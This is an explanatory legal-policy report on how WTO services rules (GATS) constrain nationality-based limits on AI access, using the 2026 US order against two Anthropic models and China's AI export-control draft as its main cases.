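# How trade-in-services rules constrain nationality-based limits on AI access

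## What kinds of limit are there, and how do trade-in-services rules work?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the United States government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order is a nationality-based limit, meaning a rule that grants or refuses access to AI based on the citizenship, country or ownership of the user or supplier.

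Many of the people such a rule affects use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and is reached over the internet. They never receive a copy, so the law on trade in services is the natural place to look for international constraints. The main treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which governments negotiated between 1986 and 1993. It has been in force since January 1995, and every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a party to it. How far the GATS constrains a limit depends a good deal on who is refusing what to whom, so it helps to sort the limits first.

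### Four kinds of limit

An outward limit restricts what suppliers on a government's territory may provide to foreigners. The June order was one insofar as it applied to people abroad. China proposed another in October 2026, with export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays an explanation from a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would apply to transfers of the underlying technology. The obvious example is a transfer of model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model. An outward limit may therefore restrict access to hosted models, or only transfers of the technology behind them.

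A government can also refuse AI to foreigners within its own borders, such as a visiting student, an immigrant engineer or the local subsidiary of a foreign firm. The June order did this as well, so it contained two limits, which a trade lawyer has to analyze separately.

An inward limit keeps foreign AI services from users on the government's territory. In October 2026 the US administration barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using products and services from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). This example is narrow, and it is legally unusual because the main GATS duties do not apply when a government buys services for its own purposes. That exemption would not cover a ban on use by private users.

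Finally, companies set their own limits. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had already tightly restricted access to Mythos over cybersecurity fears. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) described tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Those blocks affect Chinese developers, but they are not strictly a nationality rule because they target a practice.

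The GATS applies to "measures by Members", meaning acts of central, regional or local governments, or of private bodies exercising powers delegated by a government. It therefore doesn't apply when a company chooses its own customers, but a government order to drop customers is a measure. A measure can be a law, regulation, decision or administrative action, or take "any other form", so a letter to a single firm can qualify. It is less clear how much informal pressure from officials would qualify.

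### What counts as trade in services

The GATS does not really define a service. It covers any service in any sector, except those that a government supplies in the exercise of its authority, neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers (such as policing or customs administration). It does define *trade* in services, through four "modes of supply" that depend on where the supplier and the customer are when the service is supplied. The AI examples here are invented.

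| Mode | What crosses the border | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cross-border supply | The service alone | A hospital in Chile sends scans over the internet to a hosted model in Canada |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer | A Norwegian student spending a year in Japan subscribes to a Japanese AI service there |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier's business | An American AI company opens a subsidiary in Ireland and sells access from it |
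| 4. Presence of natural persons | The supplier's staff | An Indian AI firm sends an engineer to Kenya for two months to adapt a model for a bank |

"Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies. A customer can move between modes without changing subscription. When the Norwegian student flies home and keeps using the Japanese service from Oslo, for example, the supply changes from mode 2 to mode 1.

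These definitions apply to both imports and exports. The Chilean hospital's purchase is an import for Chile and an export for Canada, and it is mode 1 trade for both, as Adlung (2014) points out in *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, a WTO working paper. Export restrictions therefore fall within the treaty's subject matter, but whether any duty applies to them is a separate question.

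Some limits depend on who owns a company. The GATS, part of the WTO's *Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1995), has its own tests for a company's nationality. For a local subsidiary (mode 3), the test is ownership or control. Persons of another member own the company if they hold more than 50 per cent of its equity, and control it if they can name a majority of its directors or otherwise legally direct what it does. For a company that sells from abroad, the test is where it is incorporated and whether it does substantive business in that country or another WTO member. A company incorporated in Singapore, with real operations there and mostly Chinese shareholders, therefore counts as Singaporean when it sells over the internet to Australia. If it opens an Australian subsidiary, that subsidiary also counts as Singaporean, because its parent meets the test of incorporation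 and real business, whoever holds the parent's shares. A government that writes its own ownership rule for AI does not have to use the same tests.

### Duties in every sector

Some GATS duties bind every member in every sector the treaty covers, even if the member has made no commitments there. The most important is most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN) under Article II, which requires each member to treat the services and service suppliers of any other member no less favourably than like services and suppliers of any other country. If a government admits Korean AI services but shuts out like services from Brazil, it has an MFN problem, even if it has made no commitment on AI or any closely related service.

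The wording protects foreign *services and suppliers*. Customers do not figure in it, which will matter a good deal for outward limits.

MFN has exceptions. Members could list exemptions when they joined, and Adlung counted more than 500 listed measures, from about 100 members, by the end of 2013. In principle an exemption should last no longer than ten years. But *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), an introduction by the WTO secretariat, still put the number of members with exemptions at some 90, eighteen years after the treaty took effect. Most exemptions concern transport, audiovisual services and banking. Members may also give each other better terms in a trade agreement if it has substantial sectoral coverage and removes substantially all discrimination between the parties.

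Two other general duties could apply to limits on AI access. A government must publish its general rules affecting trade in services promptly and, except in an emergency, no later than when they take effect. It must also maintain courts or similar procedures through which an affected supplier can have an administrative decision reviewed, as far as its constitution and legal system allow.

### Duties that depend on a schedule

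The two duties that do most to open markets apply only to the service sectors a member lists in its schedule of commitments, subject to the conditions it attaches there. Adlung writes that if a government has made no commitment for a sector and mode, it would be free to ban all trade in that sector through that mode, as long as it respected MFN.

Market access, in Article XVI, is a ban on particular kinds of restriction. In a sector it has opened, and unless its schedule reserves the right, a member may not limit:

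- the number of service suppliers (by licensing only five AI companies, for instance)
- the total value of transactions or assets
- the total number of operations or quantity of output
- the number of people that a sector or a supplier may employ
- the type of legal entity or joint venture through which a supplier may operate
- the share or value of foreign investment

The list is exhaustive. A high minimum capital requirement may keep a firm out of a market, but it does not breach this article because it is not on the list. A restriction can also breach the article without discriminating. For example, a cap of five AI suppliers is a quota even if it applies to domestic and foreign companies alike.

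Article XVII, on national treatment, prohibits discrimination by requiring a member to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than its own like ones. A measure breaches this rule if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic services or suppliers. Identical wording is neither required nor sufficient. For example, a requirement that every AI supplier have a manager who lives in the country applies to all suppliers but could still burden foreign firms more.

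National treatment is optional for services, although it applies generally to trade in goods. The WTO introduction attributes this difference to tariffs. A government that must treat imported goods like domestic ones can still charge a tariff at the border. Governments mostly have no point at which to collect a tariff on services, so a general duty of equal treatment could amount to free access, which hardly any government was ready to grant in all sectors.

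Reading a schedule takes some practice, mainly because of two words. "None" means no limitations, which is a full commitment. "Unbound" means no commitment, so the government keeps its freedom. The secretariat's introduction includes a sample schedule for an imaginary member called Arcadia, with these entries for retailing:

| Mode | Limitations on market access | Limitations on national treatment |
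| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unbound, except for mail order: none | Unbound, except for mail order: none |
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | Foreign equity of at most 51 per cent | Investment grants only for companies that Arcadian nationals control |
| 4 | Unbound, except as in the horizontal section | Unbound |

The "horizontal section" of a schedule applies to all the listed sectors. Arcadia uses it to admit, among others, senior executives and specialists whom a foreign company transfers to its Arcadian office.

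If Arcadia made the same entries, without the mail-order exception, for a sector that includes hosted AI models, it could block services that arrive over the internet, because mode 1 would be unbound. It could not stop its residents from using foreign AI while they are abroad. It would have to let foreign AI companies set up in Arcadia and take stakes of up to 51 per cent, but it could deny investment grants to those under foreign control. MFN would apply throughout, because "unbound" frees a government only from its market access and national treatment obligations.

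In practice, members' schedules leave out many service sectors. Adlung reported in 2014 that members had on average scheduled no more than a third of the roughly 160 sectors in the usual classification, while developed countries and recently admitted members averaged about two-thirds. The overall average has hardly changed since. A later WTO survey chapter, *The contribution of services trade policies*, gives 34 per cent for all members, with 66 per cent for developed economies, 31 per cent for developing ones and 21 per cent for the least developed. Since 1997 the only improvements have come from countries joining the WTO.

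The gaps also vary by mode. In the selection of sectors that Adlung cites, about a third of the market access entries for mode 1 were "unbound", compared with less than a tenth for mode 2 and almost none for mode 3. Most people abroad would reach a hosted model through mode 1. Governments are usually more open in practice than their schedules require, so the availability of a foreign AI service in a country today is poor evidence that anyone has a right to supply it there.

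But a government can modify or withdraw a commitment only after negotiating with the members it affects, which normally means offering trade concessions of similar value, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US Commerce Department publication for exporters.

Newer trade agreements, including digital trade agreements, can add rules on matters such as moving data across borders. Some also reverse the GATS method by opening every sector that a party has not expressly excluded.

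### The order of the legal questions

A dispute over an AI limit raises five questions, and answering them in order saves work. Suppose Arcadia forbids its residents to use hosted models from Utopia, another imaginary WTO member.

1. **Is there a government measure affecting trade in services?** Here there is, since Arcadia has regulated the use of a service from abroad. Had Utopia's companies simply decided not to sell to Arcadians, the inquiry would stop.
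2. **Does Arcadia owe a relevant duty?** It owes MFN automatically. For market access and national treatment someone has to read its schedule, find the sector that covers hosted models, and check the entry for mode 1.
3. **Has Arcadia breached that duty?** For MFN, this means asking whether it admits like services from elsewhere. The GATS leaves "like" undefined, and two AI models can differ in many ways.
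4. **Does an exception apply?** The GATS has general exceptions for aims such as protecting public morals or human life and health, and a separate security exception in Article XIV bis. A government that has breached nothing needs neither.
5. **Can anyone enforce the duty?** Under Article XXIII a member may take another member to WTO dispute settlement. Utopia's government could bring the case. The company that lost its customers could not, and nor could the Arcadians who lost the service.

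## Which governments have limited AI access by nationality, and how?

The main examples so far are from the United States and China. For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. China has proposed controls on sending AI technology out of the country, but would still let foreigners use Chinese models over the internet. The measures also define "foreign" differently.

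| Measure | What it restricts | Who counts as foreign | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exports of advanced chips and some model weights | Depends on tiers of countries | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly removed in November 2026 |
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Any access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | People without US citizenship or permanent residence, and entities not incorporated in the US | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
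| Chinese draft export catalogue, 16 October 2026 | Transfers of 23 AI technologies | Recipients outside China | Comments closed on 15 November; exporters had to register from the first day |
| US remote computing rule, 19 November 2026 | Advanced chips for data centres with certain customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | In force |

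### The June 2026 order

Fable 5 was Anthropic's model for the general public. Mythos 5 was for cybersecurity work, and only selected organisations could use it. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, but according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave officials a preview.

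The company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and they usually concerned specific buyers.

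This requirement was far broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person in the world. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Officials acted after reports of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

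Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a "foreign person" as an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore did not cover an Indian engineer in Texas with permanent residence, but it did cover a colleague on a temporary work visa. A French company's Delaware subsidiary was not a foreign person, but any of its staff on work visas were.

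At first, these distinctions had no practical effect. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5, so Fable 5, the model for the general public, remained under the full restriction.

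Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A Reuters report of 8 July still described Mythos as available only to some trusted US organisations. That limit may reflect Anthropic's own earlier policy.

In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes Anthropic did this to comply with the order. If the company collects such data, it could obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals.

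### Commerce's case for the order

The letter cited two legal provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

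The military-intelligence provision is an awkward basis for an order that also covered Canadian nurses and Japanese students. Harvard Law Review calls the choice odd and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave BIS some basis for finding a risk, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country or use. A hostile intelligence service might work through an account in a friendly country, which could be a reason for covering all foreign persons, but it might equally work through an American account, which the order left alone.

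Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does the government's assessment work.

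Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter did not need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

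Kessler partly conceded that point. Asked whether public, industry-wide rules for evaluating the most capable models would follow, he answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But he also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. A developer deciding whether to volunteer could reasonably take that as a warning.

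### The dispute over what counts as an export

The Commerce Department's export powers apply only to exports and related transfers, even if the models were as dangerous as the department believed. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the model weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The US Commerce Department went much further and claimed control over access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law.

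To limit access by foreigners inside the United States, the Commerce Department has to rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an American company gives a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer in Boston, the law treats the design as exported to Brazil.

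Commerce had authority to restrict foreigners inside the country only if using Fable 5 counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

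How US export controls apply to people abroad depends on whether anything has left the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed similar cases and did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions remained on the BIS website and that companies had widely relied on them.

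In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has.

According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably respond that if a laboratory can extract a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, giving it access amounts to giving it the technology. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of this practice, known as distillation.

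The law review's reply is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, while computers run object code, which is nearly unintelligible to people. The deemed export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

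That is a persuasive reading of the existing rules, but it is less reassuring as policy. Distillation can give a rival many of a model's abilities without reconstructing the original, and the government was worried about those abilities. But distillation requires a large number of queries, so a concern about it would support limits on bulk querying much better than a ban that also covers a student asking for help with an essay.

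Rozenshtein also raises the possibility of treating individual outputs as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled device might qualify, and the user does receive the answer. But the letter named the two models, not any class of outputs, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone make. This theory would also cover only some answers, so it would not easily account for why a foreigner needed a licence to have a poem translated.

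Anthropic had a possible defence in an exception for software already in wide circulation, which is plausible according to Harvard Law Review. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, it is difficult to say that the model itself has circulated widely.

Lawyers seem to have become more skeptical of the order once they could read it. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, though he doubted that it covered remote use. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, which had access to the legal grounds, both call the Commerce Department's position novel. On the arguments so far, Commerce has a good claim to control the release of weights but a weak one to control ordinary use of a hosted model.

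A court may never settle the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company asked the court to annul the order and block its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

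Legion also argued that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That argument is harder to make, because the protection belongs to a different statute from the one Commerce used. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, and it could decide that there is no longer a live dispute because Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

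A ruling for Legion would not have removed the order from the scope of the GATS, because the treaty's definition of cross-border supply does not depend on what counts as an export under US law.

### Broader US rules before and after the order

The United States first tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on model weights. It set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips some of them could buy. It did not try to regulate the use of hosted models.

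In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS formally removed most of it, including the classification for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that the government had promised not to enforce. Many accounts nonetheless date the rule's rescission to the May 2025 announcement.

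The rule that removed it also created a new limit on remote computing. The United States had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop this workaround.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip capacity, and networked sites that work as one may be counted together. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is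 about 760 H100s.

The November rule uses an ownership test, unlike the June order. This test also differs from the GATS test for companies that sell from abroad. If a company is incorporated in Singapore and does real business there but has its ultimate parent in Shanghai, the November rule treats it as Chinese when it rents computing power in Japan.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying recipients with US headquarters or a US parent. Two neighbouring data centres in São Paulo could face different requirements because one has an American owner.

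The November rule concerns chips and the computing power they provide. It does not set the general standards for frontier models that Kessler predicted in July.

### China's proposals

China began considering limits on access soon after the US order, or perhaps at about the same time. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, described a month of meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce. Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai attended. Officials discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, whether closed or with downloadable weights.

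They had not settled the scope of the limits. Two of the people said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether any would take effect. According to the report, a possible hint came from a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, which had proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technologies would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unreleased or within China.

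The draft of 16 October was milder for foreigners who use hosted models. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited category would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

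For other models, the ministry's test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026) carries its answers on the main ways of doing business overseas. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) adds the ministry's explanation of how it would treat open-source technology. Together they give the following picture:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
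| --- | --- |
| Serves foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface | No export control |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | No export control |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence required, with automatic approval possible if the company uses its own overseas cloud |
| Releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
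| Shares technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | No export control |

China's draft makes much the same distinction as the older BIS opinions, between using a technology remotely and receiving it. The draft changes nothing for a business in Nairobi that sends prompts to a model in Hangzhou, but it could matter a good deal to one that wants to run a restricted model on its own servers, for instance to keep patient records inside a hospital.

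One part of the policy applied immediately. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or controller. The requirement covers exports already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global*.

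The ministry says that the revision does not target any country, and the draft does treat all foreigners alike, distinguishing only between China and the rest of the world. Later licensing decisions could still favor some foreigners over others. The registration form already collects the recipient, destination and intended use.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), one reason for the lighter treatment of hosted services is that it lets Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government monitors transfers of sensitive technology. These companies have attracted many foreign customers with low prices and would have lost them under a ban like the American one.

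### Limits that companies set themselves

Some nationality-based limits come from companies. In 2025 Anthropic adopted a rule against serving Chinese-owned customers. Because this rule is based on ownership, it resembles the November chip rule more than the June order, under which a Chinese company's US-incorporated subsidiary was not a foreign person.

A company can also stop its own staff from using a foreign model. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The American supplier and a Chinese employer may therefore both bar an engineer in Hangzhou from using the product, even if neither government has issued an order about it.

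Other limits are harder to attribute to a government. HSF Kramer cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same launch, in which a developer announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a few trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. No published order required the limit, so it is uncertain whether trade law would treat it as the government's or the company's.

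## Is access to a hosted AI model covered by services commitments?

A government measure that restricts access to a hosted model almost certainly falls within the GATS. It is harder to say which entry in a schedule of commitments covers the model, because governments wrote many of these entries in the early 1990s. Data processing, which many governments have opened to foreign suppliers, is probably the best fit for a general-purpose model.

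### Measures "affecting trade in services"

Article I applies the GATS to measures by members "affecting trade in services". The leading case on the word "affecting" is *EC – Bananas III* (1997), in which the European Communities (now the EU) argued that its import licensing rules for bananas concerned only trade in goods. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, disagreed. It read "affecting" as having an effect on something, which is broader than regulating or governing it. The licensing rules dealt with goods, but they also affected banana wholesalers, and wholesaling is a service.

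A ban on using a hosted model easily meets this test, and rules that affect users less directly may meet it too. Under the GATS, supplying a service includes producing, distributing, marketing, selling and delivering it. The US remote computing rule of November 2026 controls chips, which are goods, but it also affects companies that rent out computing power. The Appellate Body accepted that one measure can fall under both the GATS and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods. A panel could therefore examine the rule's effect on chips under the GATT and its effect on computing services under the GATS.

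The European Communities also objected that some of the banana companies were vertically integrated and provided services only to themselves. The Appellate Body answered that a company is a service supplier to the extent that it supplies a service, whatever else it does. An AI laboratory that uses most of its computing power for its own research is still a service supplier when it sells access to a model.

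### When a company's refusal counts as the government's

A company's own policy normally falls outside the GATS, so another government could not challenge Anthropic's 2025 rule against Chinese-owned customers. The staggered release of GPT-5.6 is a harder case, because the US government reportedly asked for it. The closest precedent is a 1988 dispute over computer chips, before the WTO existed.

In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to monitor the prices of semiconductors that Japanese companies exported to other countries, to prevent sales below cost. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, asked producers not to export below cost, but no law required them to comply. When the European Economic Community complained, Japan replied that the companies were limiting exports in their own interest and that there was no government measure to challenge.

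The GATT panel in *Japan – Semiconductors* rejected this defence. The article at issue refers to "measures", not to laws or regulations, so a request could qualify without being legally binding. The panel accepted that some requests would not qualify, since governments deal with industry in many ways, down to occasional consultations with advisory committees. It asked two questions:

- Did companies have sufficient incentives or disincentives to go along with the request?
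- Did the restriction depend essentially on government action?

The panel answered yes to both. Companies knew what their government had promised Washington and that it could identify anyone selling below cost, because exporters had to report their prices or face a fine or up to six months in prison. MITI used forecasts of supply and demand to press producers to cut output. Some companies had kept producing and selling as before in the first months of the arrangement, when the pressure was lighter, which suggested to the panel that they would not have held back on their own. The panel concluded that the system differed from a formal export control only in form. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan responded to the ruling by collecting price information only after export.

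The ruling interpreted the treaty on goods and does not bind a panel applying the GATS. But the GATS also refers to "measures" and defines them broadly, so the reasoning should apply fairly well to it too.

The US system of pre-release review is a good test case. The executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance. According to HSF Kramer, the government had not published the procedures or standards for these reviews as of late June. On paper, the system looks like the sort of consultation that the semiconductor panel would not have ruled against.

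Developers have incentives to take part in the review. Anthropic received its letter ten days after the president signed the order, and Kessler's later testimony to Congress gave developers another reason to participate. HSF Kramer concludes that staying out carries significant risk. A company might reasonably expect to fare worse if it refused, although a defender of the system could point out that taking part offered little protection, since Anthropic had given officials a preview and received the letter anyway.

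Whether a limit depends on the government has to be decided separately for each launch. In April 2026, two months before the executive order, Anthropic confined Mythos to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, technology companies and the US government because it considered the model too dangerous for public release. That looks like the company's own decision. The GPT-5.6 launch is a better candidate for a government measure, if OpenAI would have released the model widely without the request. A complaining government would need evidence of what officials asked for, which may be hard to get when the requests are private. It would also have to show a breach, and a delay that applies equally to everyone may not be one.

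### Which sector fits

Many governments based their schedules on the WTO's *Services Sectoral Classification List* (1991), usually known by its document number, W/120. It divides services into twelve sectors and links most of their subsectors to codes in the United Nations' *Provisional Central Product Classification* (CPC). The list includes telex and telegraph services but does not mention AI. There are four main candidates for a hosted model:

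| Heading | CPC code | Argument for | Argument against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data processing, under computer services | 843 | A remote computer processes the user's input and returns a result | The description has calculation and tabulation in mind, not writing an essay |
| Database services, under computer services | 844 | Users get information that the supplier has gathered from many sources | A model generates its answers and does not simply look up stored records |
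| Online information and data processing, under telecommunications | 7523 and part of 843 | Users reach the model over a network | Users pay for the answer, not for the connection |
| The sector of the final use | 9312 for medical services, for example | The customer may be buying a diagnosis or legal advice | A general-purpose model has many uses, and its supplier may not know which one a customer has in mind |

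The UN's description of data processing is old but fits access to a hosted AI model quite well. As reproduced in the Taiwan WTO Center's *CPC與W120對照表*, a table matching the CPC and W/120 classifications, it covers key punching, but also computer calculation and the rental of computer time. Under this description, a customer who buys computer time from their own premises is also buying telecommunications services. That is close to what happens when someone in Nairobi sends a prompt to a data centre in Oregon.

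The telecommunications heading fits a hosted model less well. According to the Taiwan WTO Center, the UN describes electronic message and information services as the network and related services needed to send messages or to access and manipulate information in databases. A hosted model needs these services, but they are not what its customers mainly want.

A complaining government can argue for several headings at once. In 2020, when the United States moved to bar downloads of the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, China said that US commitments on advertising, computer services, telecommunications, audiovisual services and entertainment covered the apps. But a panel has to settle on one heading for each service, because the Appellate Body held in *US – Gambling*, a dispute over online betting, that the sectors in a schedule are mutually exclusive. If they overlapped, a government could promise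 full access to a service under one heading and none under another. W/120 makes it hard to choose one heading, because it uses code 843 for data processing under computer services and part of the same code under telecommunications.

A later case about payment cards shows how a panel might choose. When someone pays by card, one company may authorise the payment and another may clear and settle it between banks. The United States argued that these steps formed one service and that China had opened it under "payment and money transmission services". China argued that they were separate services.

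The WTO panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012) agreed with the United States on this point. It asked whether the components combine into a new and distinct service that customers buy as a single service, and held that it did not matter whether one company or several supplied them. It also cited the UN's rule that when a service seems to fit two categories, the more specific description applies. If that does not settle the classification, a composite service is classified under the component that gives it its essential character.

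A hosted model combines a data centre, a trained model, an interface and a network connection, often from different companies. Customers buy these together as a single service, so a panel would probably classify them that way. The network connection does not give the service its essential character, which is another reason to doubt that it belongs under the telecommunications heading.

That leaves data processing and the sector of the final use. Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that a generic commitment on cross-border insurance decisions should cover decisions made by AI. Chander also considers the objection that AI is merely a method, and that trade law concerns what a company provides, not how it makes it. This objection may help the supplier, because if AI is only a method, an insurer that uses it to decide claims is still supplying insurance.

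The classification should depend on what the customer is buying. A clinic in Lima that subscribes to a product for diagnosing skin cancer may be buying a medical service, while a doctor there who occasionally asks a general-purpose chatbot questions is more plausibly buying data processing.

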